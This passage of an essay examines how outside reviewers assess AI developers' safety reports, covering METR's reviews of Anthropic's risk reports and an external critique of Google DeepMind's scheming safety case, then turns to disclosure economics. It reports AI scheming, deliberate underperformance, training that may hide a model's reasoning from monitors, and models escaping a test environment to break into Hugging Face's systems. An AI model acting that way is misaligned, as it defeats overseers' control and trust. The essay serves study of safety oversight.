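- *Justification.* Does METR agree with the reasons the developer gives the public?
- *Balance.* Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
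- *Materiality.* Do any of the cuts bear on METR's disagreements with the developer?

The cuts to the pilot report were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred and gave misuse or commercial sensitivity as the reason. METR agreed with those reasons and confirmed that the markings were accurate, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else had been cut.

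The only real difficulty was over whether omitted information was material. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and had removed its estimate of how much more computation it had used to train Opus 4. METR thought the removal was appropriate but asked for a summary. Readers of the final report learn that Anthropic gave METR such an estimate, so they know the evidence exists, which claim depends on it and who has seen it. METR disclosed that it could not directly verify the figures.

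For Opus 4.6, METR compared five removed passages with the reasons given in the footnotes. Anthropic cited intellectual property for four. METR accepted that label, although one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic removed the fifth for "public safety", and METR suggested that it also mention operational security. METR thought Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little downside. The removals had little influence on METR's conclusions.

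But the tests apply only to passages that a developer has written and then removed, so a developer could pass all four and still publish very little of its evidence. Anthropic gave METR other information about Opus 4.6 in private correspondence, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included it. The report on automated research had no marked cuts for METR to judge, yet it relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and the staff survey. METR did not assess the decision to leave those out either.

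Private evidence also changed the list of weaknesses that readers saw. METR had recorded a significant issue about whether Opus 4.6's training tasks rewarded it for seeking power, but reduced it to a minor issue after Anthropic sent the results of automated scans and a human review. The scan had failed on 4% of the training environments, but staff did a basic check of those and found nothing that seemed more worrying than in the rest. METR labels some other entries "resolved by private correspondence". In a register's terms, this label is a disposition, but an unusual one, because the public learns that the doubt was resolved but doesn't see all the evidence that resolved it.

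### Two corrections that came from asking

METR's questions twice led to a correction of something Anthropic had said. The first correction began with a checklist in the pilot. METR listed ten assumptions on which its assessment would depend and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that nobody at Anthropic knew of a reason why test results would be unusually misleading, and another was that METR had received all the information that researchers would consider essential. Anthropic therefore had to answer explicitly, so METR didn't have to infer from silence that nothing was wrong. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

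One question was about the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of good intentions if the developer's training has discouraged the model from writing certain thoughts there. Anthropic first told METR that the training pressure on this text was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and wrote in the final version that the error came from internal miscommunications that METR's questions had brought to light. The people writing the report had not known about this weakness, so they could not have listed it.

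The second correction concerned the survey behind the report on automated research. Anthropic's tests of autonomy had mostly stopped being useful because its models scored too well on them, so it asked 16 staff members about Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven people answered "unlikely", the most reassuring option available, which was defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic followed up with the other five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

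One of the five had never answered the question. Anthropic told METR privately that this person "was clearly answering something different", and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in its original review. METR proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered, and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. The sixteenth person may well have agreed with the others, but Anthropic had no answer from them to support its original sentence.

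The correction changes one answer in sixteen, and METR's other criticisms of the survey matter more. The result would have looked the same whether all sixteen people thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher or a 1% chance. Only people who gave alarming answers received a follow-up, in direct messages, where they may have felt more pressure to sound reassuring, although METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. Participants read in the opening line that the results would help to rule a danger level in or out, and a heading above the main question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR had also found in earlier research that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. It recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either adding an answer for chances below 1% or letting people enter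 any percentage.

METR published two versions of this review in 2026, so readers can compare the issues listed in each. The original covers the report as Anthropic first published it, and the updated one allows for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. In the updated version, METR dropped two issues, including the missing answer, and reported no remaining problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still considered the evidence inadequate. METR dropped the issues before it had seen the corrections in the public report, and it promised another review if the actual changes affected its opinion. It also recommended that people read the original review. During the pilot, METR had published only the last version, which mentions that an earlier draft contained six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version has three and nine, but some of those are new, so readers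 can't tell how many of the original issues were removed or, for the most part, what they were.

### Anthropic's response to the pilot

Anthropic published the pilot report with METR's review and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety work. Both reviews endorsed the report's assessment of the risk but raised doubts about its argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, wrote that they largely agreed with the reviews and saw many ways to improve the report and the safeguards. They had substantially revised their account of how sabotage might happen, and the work had supported changes to training meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

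They wrote that they did not endorse every concern and that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus. An appendix to the report notes some of the improvements they agreed with, but the announcement does not identify the concerns they rejected. A reader has to compare the report with the reviews to learn how they handled each objection.

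Bowman and colleagues also explained that they chose the name "risk report" because they were describing the existing level of risk and did not claim to have met a standard fixed in advance, as the term "safety case" might suggest. In a talk titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman said that AI safety had not reached the level of rigour that people often associate with that term. METR could say that it agreed the risk was very low, but it had no agreed standard for judging whether the evidence was good enough.

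The internal reviewers had the same information as the authors, checked the facts and repeated parts of the analysis. They disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. METR received a draft of the internal critique early in its own review, so agreement between the two reviews is weaker confirmation than if they had been independent.

### A review of Google DeepMind's case from the outside

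In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published what they called a "safety case" about scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. To do so, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows its own circumstances and can use that knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short in tests. Google DeepMind published its own list of possible defeaters with the argument.

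*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety case using Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield helped develop. Stephen Barrett also led the work on the hacking example. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, without privileged access to the model or to internal documents. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

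Each member first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. The team then checked what the case covered and whether its steps followed logically. Two people each took one branch of the argument and criticised the other's work. Because the paper did not describe the whole system, the reviewers wrote their own description, including tools, memory and human supervisors. They worked out for themselves how the system could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that Google DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

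Outside reviewers praised the paper for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its possible defeaters. Their own list has 20 doubts, and they mark ten as ones Google DeepMind had already noted. Those ten concern different parts of the argument from the other ten.

| Part of the argument | Noted by Google DeepMind | Added by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the main claim | 0 | 1 |
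| A model needs both abilities to cause severe harm | 0 | 3 |
| It needs basic situational awareness | 0 | 2 |
| It needs the stealth of the most skilled humans | 5 | 1 |
| Tests of stealth | 3 | 1 |
| Tests of situational awareness | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Google DeepMind had carefully examined its tests and its assumption that people would supervise AI as closely as they supervise employees. But it had noted none of the doubts on the list about its main claim or about whether a model needs both abilities. The reviewers added, for example, that the main claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the argument covers only harm through scheming. Developers may find this kind of flaw harder to see than a weak test because they know what they meant.

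The even split is only approximate. One admitted doubt, about deliberate underperformance and poor elicitation, appears twice because it affects both sets of tests. The reviewers also list the doubt that a pass mark was arbitrary as their own, although elsewhere they quote Google DeepMind calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They had read the company's list before finishing theirs, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many weaknesses are missing from both lists.

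Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues gave Google DeepMind little credit for admitting half the doubts. The company had called its defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company had accepted the remaining risks, and objected that it had neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable. Because an unresolved doubt leaves a case incomplete under Assurance 2.0, the reviewers declined to assess how much confidence the main claim deserved.

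The reviewers also drew on the admissions in their counter-cases. Google DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might perform badly on purpose. The reviewers pointed out that the company gave no reason to rule this out but still relied on the results. Their counter-case about human oversight starts from doubts the company had listed, such as the economic incentive to supervise AI less closely than people.

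The rest of their criticism concerned evidence that was missing or weaker than it seemed. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They concluded that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability in practical use. The paper promised "threat modelling and examples" to show that humans under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short analogy. They countered it with two corporate disasters caused by ordinary software changes. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 may have cost the British economy alone $2 billion or more, and a 2012 error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million. The second example falls short of the reviewers' own $1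 billion threshold for severe harm, which they had to choose because Google DeepMind had not defined the term.

How fair the verdict is depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as exploratory research, and they applied the standard for a release decision. A list of unresolved defeaters is a serious fault by that standard, but it would be ordinary good practice in a research paper, where it would give other researchers something to work on. The paper does not include a response from the company, which might have settled the question.

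METR's reviews and this one also address different questions. METR considers whether the developer's conclusion is probably right, given everything METR knows, while Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues consider whether the document establishes it. Their verdicts on the second question are closer than they first appear, because METR also decided in May that Anthropic's report had not established its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion for other reasons. A public review is easier to use when it answers both questions separately, as METR's did.

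### Judging the weak points first

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues advise reviewers to ask the developer which parts of its case it considers weakest and how serious it thinks the remaining risks are, but to form their own view of both before reading the reply. A reviewer who starts with the developer's list is likely to spend their time on the items in it. In this case, such a reviewer might have studied supervision and testing closely and never questioned the wording of the main claim.

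The advice is hard to follow when the list of weaknesses is part of the document under review, as it was here. The team had its members work alone before discussing anything, which at least stopped them from influencing each other. A developer could help by putting its list in a separate file and sending it after the reviewers have written theirs. It could still publish just as much, because the order matters only to the reviewers.

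The team members first read the case alone, and their notes from that reading, taken together, already contained many of the doubts the team later developed in detail. The more experienced members found more of them. The reviewers suggest that in a closer exchange with the developer, they could have rejected the case early on the grounds they found at the start, and asked for the missing documents before spending months on the details.

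### What the reviewers disclosed about themselves

A review is also a kind of safety claim, so readers need to know its weaknesses. At the end of their project, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues went back to their first notes and published four points they had not pursued. One is that Google DeepMind treats scheming ability as all-or-nothing, when a model might have it in part. They also disclosed that some members had never worked on a safety case, and that formally weighing the evidence had been a useful exercise but had produced nothing they could use directly. They do not list as a limitation that the team that judged the method a success included one of its developers.

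METR's disclosures mostly concern its dependence on Anthropic. In the pilot, METR wanted to catch misrepresentations by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but it had spoken to only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but an interview with one volunteer is weak evidence. It also could not publish the answers. METR acknowledged at the time that it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that its procedures would not withstand a developer who set out to game the review.

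Anthropic also had some control over publication. Under its confidentiality agreement with METR, it read the pilot review in advance, and METR reported that Anthropic asked for no changes. The terms for the May 2026 review gave Anthropic more control. It could redact sensitive information, though METR could say that it had done so, and it could veto the entire review. It did neither. METR disclosed the veto right and said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future. Readers can't tell from a published review how often a developer has blocked others, but Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that this one was under way, so a veto would have been hard to keep quiet.

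Anthropic had argued that AI research was an early indicator for automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but said it had not investigated the claim in depth, because it lacked the relevant knowledge of fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Its agreement that the risk is very low "in any domain" therefore rests partly on a claim it had not checked closely.

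More access removes some of these limits and introduces others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes reviews in which outsiders work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

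According to Charnock and colleagues' summary of METR's account, the investigators at OpenAI could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant data from the company's infrastructure. They also had far too much material for a small team to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The disclosure about the agents is especially useful to readers, because what the investigators read in the logs themselves deserves more trust than what an agent reported to them. Any claim that something did *not* appear in the logs also depends on how well the agents searched.

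Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators report in detail at least every three months, including their main limitations and uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether a removal was material to their conclusions. If the developer refused them information, it would have to tell them why. Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish a reply saying which recommendations it will adopt and how, and to report on its progress afterwards. Anthropic's response to the pilot reviews partly met this recommendation, since it described some changes but did not answer the objections one by one.

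## What can a reader infer from an admission, or from silence?

Anthropic's response to its pilot reviewers left some of their objections unanswered, and readers have to decide what that means. The company may have had a good reply but no time to write it, or no good reply at all. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s in markets where sellers know more about a product than buyers do. Their disclosure theory shows what a rational reader should conclude from silence, though later experiments show that many people conclude something else.

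### When silence is bad news

Suppose a seller offers a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) assumes that the seller can stay silent or be vague ("at least three") but cannot lie, because the buyers will count the apples later and hold the seller to a guarantee. The buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then conclude that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 does better by speaking up, and the same reasoning applies to 98 and every number below it. Only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain by speaking up. Economists call this process unravelling. It also applies to vague statements. Buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven".

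*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but cannot falsify them. The buyer's best policy is extreme scepticism, which means assuming that anything withheld is as bad as it could be. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a test that everyone runs, whose results cost nothing to publish and are easy to verify. If outsiders knew this, they could treat an unpublished result as the worst possible one.

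These conditions are hard to meet. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". METR obtained a similar assurance from Anthropic during the pilot, but could do little to check it.

Publishing also usually has drawbacks for a developer, which may include spending staff time, giving away trade secrets or describing a weakness that attackers could use. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises work by Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia, who showed that when disclosure has a cost, every seller whose quality is below some threshold stays silent. Silence is then still a bad sign on average, but the undisclosed results may be mediocre rather than terrible. METR's tests of a redaction help because readers learn from them that the evidence exists and why the developer withheld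 it.

The same 2026 paper applies the theory to the age of information. If proving how recent a measurement is takes any money or effort, only people with fresh measurements will prove it, and the others will leave the date out. A reader should therefore suspect that an undated register is old, at least if adding a date would have been easy.

In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, say five out of twenty. The salesman reports the five most favourable, and the buyer assumes that none of the other fifteen is better than the worst of those five. Similarly, if a developer summarises a long evaluation by selecting a handful of test results, a sceptical reader should assume that none of the omitted results is better than the least flattering one reported.

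### When the test may never have been run

The accounting researcher Ronald Dye asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the business. One reason is that shareholders cannot tell whether a manager has a forecast at all, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

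DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, give an example from their own profession. A doctoral student looking for a job sends a paper to a journal. If the journal asks for revisions, she tells employers. If it rejects the paper, she says nothing, and employers cannot tell her from a student who never submitted one or is still waiting for an answer. This hurts students who have not submitted, because they cannot prove that they haven't. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) makes the same point about sellers who decline to take a test. Buyers who see no score must allow for the possibility that the seller took the test and did badly.

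A numerical example shows how much to allow. Suppose that for a given safety test, there is a 50% chance that the developer did not run it, a 30% chance that the developer ran it and got a good result, and a 20% chance that the developer ran it and got a bad one. The developer publishes only good results. It therefore stays silent 70% of the time, and in 20 of those 70 cases it is hiding something:

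chance of a bad result, given silence = 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 29%

Before looking for a published result, the reader put the chance of a hidden bad result at 20%, so silence raises it only modestly. The most likely explanation is still that nobody ran the test. More generally, if *r* is the chance that the developer ran the test and *b* the chance that a test, once run, gives a bad result, then:

chance of a bad result, given silence = *rb* / (1 − *r* + *rb*)

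The answer depends heavily on *r*. If *b* stays at 40% but 95% of developers run the test, the probability that a silent developer got a bad result is 88%. If only 10% run it, the probability is 4%. So silence about a routine test, such as whether a model refuses openly harmful requests, should worry readers far more than silence about an expensive or unusual one. People who know the field can interpret silence better because they have a better idea of what developers routinely test.

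A developer can also be silent about part of a test. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a fund manager who can pass off a long trading record as a short one by leaving out the years with low returns. Investors who don't know when the fund started can't tell that years are missing. Similarly, a developer who reports three successful runs may have made three or thirty. If the developer states the total number of runs in advance, readers can tell whether any have been left out.

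The developer usually chooses the test as well. In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller publishes the result. Sellers lose nothing by merging all the results they would publish into a single "pass", so they tend to choose pass/fail tests if these are cheaper or more likely to give a clear answer. They also set the pass mark too low. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a regulator could make the published results more informative by imposing a minimum standard. Without one, a reader who learns that an AI model "passed" knows only that it met a pass mark the developer chose.

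### Declarations that a test was not run

One remedy is to require developers to state which tests they did not run. If they all tell the truth, a developer that says nothing about a test must have run it and got a bad result. But a developer with a bad result can lie and say it did not run the test.

| What happened | Chance | No rule | Rule, and everyone is truthful | Rule, but bad results become "not run" |
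|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not run | 50% | Silence | "Not run" | "Not run" |
| Run, good result | 30% | Published | Published | Published |
| Run, bad result | 20% | Silence | Silence | "Not run" |
| **Chance that silence hides a bad result** | | 29% | 100% | Nobody is silent |
| **Chance that "not run" hides a bad result** | | No such statements | 0% | 29% |

If every developer with a bad result lies, the rule achieves nothing, because "not run" then hides a bad result 29% of the time, just as silence did. If half of them lie, the figure falls to 17% (0.1 / 0.6), and if one in ten lies, it falls to about 4%. A "not tested" entry in a register therefore deserves about as much trust as the reader has in the developer, unless somebody else can check it, such as an outside reviewer with access to the developer's computing logs or staff who are free to contradict the company.

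The rule also has to cover tests that gave no clear answer. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive announces high quality when a test finds it and otherwise stays silent, so that bad results look like inconclusive ones. Suppose that 10 of the example's 50 percentage points for "not run" are tests that the developer ran without a clear result. If the rule requires developers only to declare truthfully which tests they did not run, silence could mean either a bad result or an unclear one, and the probability of a bad result is 67% (0.2 / 0.3) rather than 100%.

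Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must compensate buyers if an investigator later finds that the seller withheld information. Over a wide range of cases, higher damages lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's product, which makes silence more attractive. In the simplest version of the model, concealment becomes unprofitable only when the expected damages exceed the amount by which the seller overcharged. If investigators catch one concealment in four, damages must be more than four times the overcharge. A fine paid to a regulator would not raise the price in this way, but it too must be large enough to make up for undetected cases.

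*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information showing that the news is less bad than investors feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, if outsiders found a serious flaw in an AI model and its developer promptly produced an old test showing that the flaw was limited, readers could conclude that the developer had been withholding the test.

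### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

A developer that must publish bad results has less reason to look for them. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) presents a model in which sellers test their products and disclose what they learn unless disclosure is compulsory.

With the earlier numbers, a developer can expect to gain from running a test only if it is free to hide a bad result. Suppose a reader's confidence in a model is 1 after a good result and 0 after a bad one, and 60% of tests come out well. A developer that truthfully declares "not run" gets a confidence of 0.6. A developer that runs the test and must publish also gets 0.6 on average, so reputation gives it no reason to run even an inexpensive test. If publication is voluntary, silence leads to a confidence of about 0.43, because some silent developers are hiding bad results. A developer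 that runs the test can then expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.43 ≈ 0.77, compared with 0.43 if it doesn't run it.

Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) analyses this trade-off for firms that sell possibly dangerous products. In their model, firms test less under compulsory disclosure than under voluntary disclosure, but they keep some incentive to test because they can adjust their prices to the result. Either system can be better for society, because compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of what firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to find out more, and consumers then hear more good news. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has information, since otherwise a firm could claim that it never ran the test.

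More testing is not always an advantage. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose. Some information only changes who gains from a sale, but a developer can use a bad result from a test of dangerous AI capabilities to delay a release or add safeguards. This is a reason to worry more about discouraging such tests.

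Polinsky and Shavell think compulsory disclosure of test results would be desirable if regulators could also require the right tests, but they doubt that regulators know enough to specify them. American bicycle makers had to test their brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but not with a heavier one, and did not have to test the durability of brake cables. A list of compulsory AI tests would have similar gaps and would go out of date faster.

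Readers can also trust untested models less. If developers can partly predict a test's result, those who expect a bad one are the most likely to skip the test. Polinsky and Shavell note that consumers should then assume an untested product is more dangerous than average. A truthful "not run" is therefore mildly bad news too, particularly when the test is cheap and the developer gives no reason for skipping it.

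### What an admission reveals

An admission may change how a reader interprets silence elsewhere in the same document. Suppose half of developers publish every result and the other half publish only good ones. The candid developers are silent about a test 50% of the time, because they didn't run it, while the selective ones are silent 70% of the time, because they also withhold bad results. If a reader doesn't know which kind of developer wrote a report, the chance that silence about a test hides a bad result is 17% (0.1 / 0.6).

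Suppose the report contains a damaging admission about another test. If only candid developers make such admissions, the reader can conclude that the developer is candid and never ran the missing test. If selective developers make them half as often as candid ones, the chance of a hidden bad result falls to 12%. The inference weakens as selective developers become more willing to make the same admission, and some authors do use doubt strategically. A reader can infer little about an author's candour from "More research is needed", which carries no risk for the author, and much more from an admission that a reviewer could use to reject the main claim.

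An admission can also cast doubt on the authors' methods, as Anthropic's did when it told METR about the faulty experiments on Opus 4.6. Readers can reasonably think better of the authors' honesty and worse of their laboratory. Which effect is larger probably depends on how the fault was discovered. Finding it through routine checks suggests the checks work, whereas finding it only because an outsider asked suggests there may be more faults.

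### How people respond to silence

People are often less suspicious of silence than the theory recommends. In a laboratory game in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. The first player earned more when a second player guessed high, and the second earned more for guessing accurately. Since everyone knew that the first player had seen the number, the theory predicts that guessers would take a blank report to mean the lowest number, so first players would reveal anything higher. But first players revealed high numbers and hid low ones. Without repeated feedback on the true numbers, many guessers guessed too high when the report was blank, and the first players expected this.

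Film distributors sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before its release, usually because they expect bad reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and estimated that withholding films from critics raised American box-office revenue by 10 to 30%. Fans were disappointed by these films, which suggests that some had not taken the missing reviews as a warning.

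Expert reviewers should do better, since they know which tests are routine and can ask about the missing ones. But the players in the laboratory improved through repeated feedback, which reviewers of safety reports seldom get. They may learn what a developer left out only years later, or never. If they wrote a list of expected tests before reading the report, they would at least notice any that were missing.

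### How people respond to candour

The evidence suggests that admitting a weakness usually has a small effect on readers' trust, and that the effect depends on how the author handles the weakness. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999) combined about a hundred comparisons between one-sided messages and two-sided ones, which also mention the arguments against. Two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages when they answered the opposing arguments (a correlation of about 0.08), and slightly less persuasive when they mentioned the arguments without answering them (about −0.05). A correlation of 0.08 is roughly the difference between persuading 54 people out of 100 and persuading 46.

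A register entry marked "fixed", with evidence, resembles the answered argument, and one marked "accepted" or "not tested" resembles the unanswered one. So authors who care only about persuasion would publish their closed entries and leave out the open ones, which a safety reviewer needs most. Most of the experiments used advertisements or messages on public issues, with non-expert audiences. Experts can judge whether an answer is good, so a weak one will probably help an author less with them.

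Readers' trust also depends on who states the weakness. In Jensen (2008), *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research*, 601 people read news stories about cancer studies, with or without the studies' limitations. They found the scientists who had done the research more trustworthy when a story reported limitations and attributed them to those scientists rather than to outside ones. This is encouraging for authors who keep a register, although trusting a scientist is different from agreeing with a conclusion. A reviewer who trusts authors more because of their candour may also check their work less carefully.

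In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested a simpler kind of admission. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, they showed 5,780 people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. This favours giving the size of an error in a register as a range wherever possible.

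In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, the figures came from bodies with nothing to sell, and the uncertainty was routine. A developer who admits that a model may have been hiding its abilities is telling readers that the main conclusion could be false, so their trust in it *should* fall, perhaps by a lot. Reviewers are also used to ranges and might distrust a developer that offers none. The experiments are therefore best taken as evidence that readers do not punish a source merely for stating uncertainty.

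### When disclosure makes conduct worse

Disclosure can also change how the person making it behaves. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others earned more when the estimates were high. Only some of the people advised by the second group were told about this conflict of interest.

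| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | about $16 | about $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

People discounted advice by about $6 when the adviser declared a conflict, instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, so the estimates still went up. Disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced those of the people they advised. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they may feel free to exaggerate once the other person has been warned.

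Authors who list weaknesses in a register may likewise state a bolder conclusion than they otherwise would have. The experiment is only suggestive here, because the advisers disclosed a motive rather than a flaw in evidence, and they were playing for small sums with no reputation to protect. The people they advised also could not examine the jar, whereas an expert reviewer can often examine some of the evidence and can check whether the conclusion has been narrowed to reflect any serious weaknesses on the list.

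Professional reviewers can show a related effect. In *Recognition v. Disclosure, Auditor Tolerance for Misstatement, and the Reliability of Stock-Compensation and Lease Information* (2006), Libby, Nelson and Hunton gave 44 audit partners at large accounting firms a set of accounts containing errors. The partners required more correction of an error in the main financial statements than of the same error in the notes. They apparently held the notes to a lower standard, although investors can read both. Reviewers of AI papers may be just as forgiving of a problem that appears only in an appendix, which is where Pinto placed the flaw that could undo one of his main results.

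### What conferences promise authors

Researchers who submit papers to conferences have a particular reason to keep quiet about weaknesses, because referees can reject their work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has required a checklist with every paper since 2021. Authors must state on it whether they discuss the limitations of their work. They can answer "yes", "no" (the paper has limitations but doesn't discuss them) or "not applicable" (it has none). They can therefore no longer stay silent about whether a paper has limitations, but they can still falsely claim that it has none, which is the weakness described earlier. NeurIPS also promises in its guidelines that referees will be "specifically instructed to not penalize honesty concerning limitations", and on the review form it tells them to reward authors for being open.

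The guidelines also say that it may be worse for authors if referees discover a limitation the paper doesn't mention. Whether this should persuade a calculating author depends on how often referees find flaws. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, inserted nine major errors into papers and sent them to referees of the *British Medical Journal*. On the first paper, the referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine, or 29%. At that rate, an author with a single referee does better to hide a flaw unless the penalty for being caught is at least about three and a half times the penalty for admitting it. With three referees who work independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw rises to 64%, and the penalty for being caught only has to be about 1.6 times as large as the penalty for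 admitting it. The ratio needed in practice is probably somewhere in between, since referees tend to notice the same errors.

Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, require every paper to have a section headed "Limitations", and the organisers can reject a paper without review if it is missing. The section doesn't count towards the page limit, so it takes no space from the results. The organisers of the 2023 conference warned that noting only that the experiments were in English would probably not be enough. Since every paper now has the section, readers can't infer anything about the authors from its presence. They have to judge its contents, and an author can still fill it with harmless points.

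### Whether referees keep the promise

There is little direct evidence on whether referees follow these instructions. An obvious test would be to send some referees a paper with a frank account of its limitations and others the same paper without it, then compare their recommendations. No such study appears to have been published for NeurIPS or the ACL conferences.

Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) used the same design in a medical experiment, *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*. They sent referees at two orthopaedics journals one of two versions of an invented trial. The methods were identical, but the treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other. Of the referees who saw the positive version, 97% recommended publication, compared with 80% of the others. The others also found about twice as many of the planted errors and gave the identical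 methods a lower score. The study concerned results rather than limitations, but it shows that experts' views of a method can depend on something that ought to be irrelevant. An author might reasonably fear that a frank admission would have the same effect.

Authors cannot tell from their own rejections whether admitting weaknesses hurts a paper's chances, because too much else varies. In 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review about a tenth of its submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of those papers. With that much variation, even a large penalty for candour is hard to detect. If candour lowered the chance of acceptance from 25% to 20%, an experiment would need roughly 1,100 papers in each group to detect the difference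 reliably, and NeurIPS receives enough submissions to run one.

### What peer review does to stated limitations

Medical researchers have measured how the limitations in a paper change between submission and publication. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations and strength of claims in randomized trial reports* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) compared the submitted and published versions of 446 reports of randomised trials. All appeared in 2015 in *BMJ Open* or one of 27 BioMed Central journals. Software counted the sentences that acknowledged a limitation and scored how cautiously the claims were worded.

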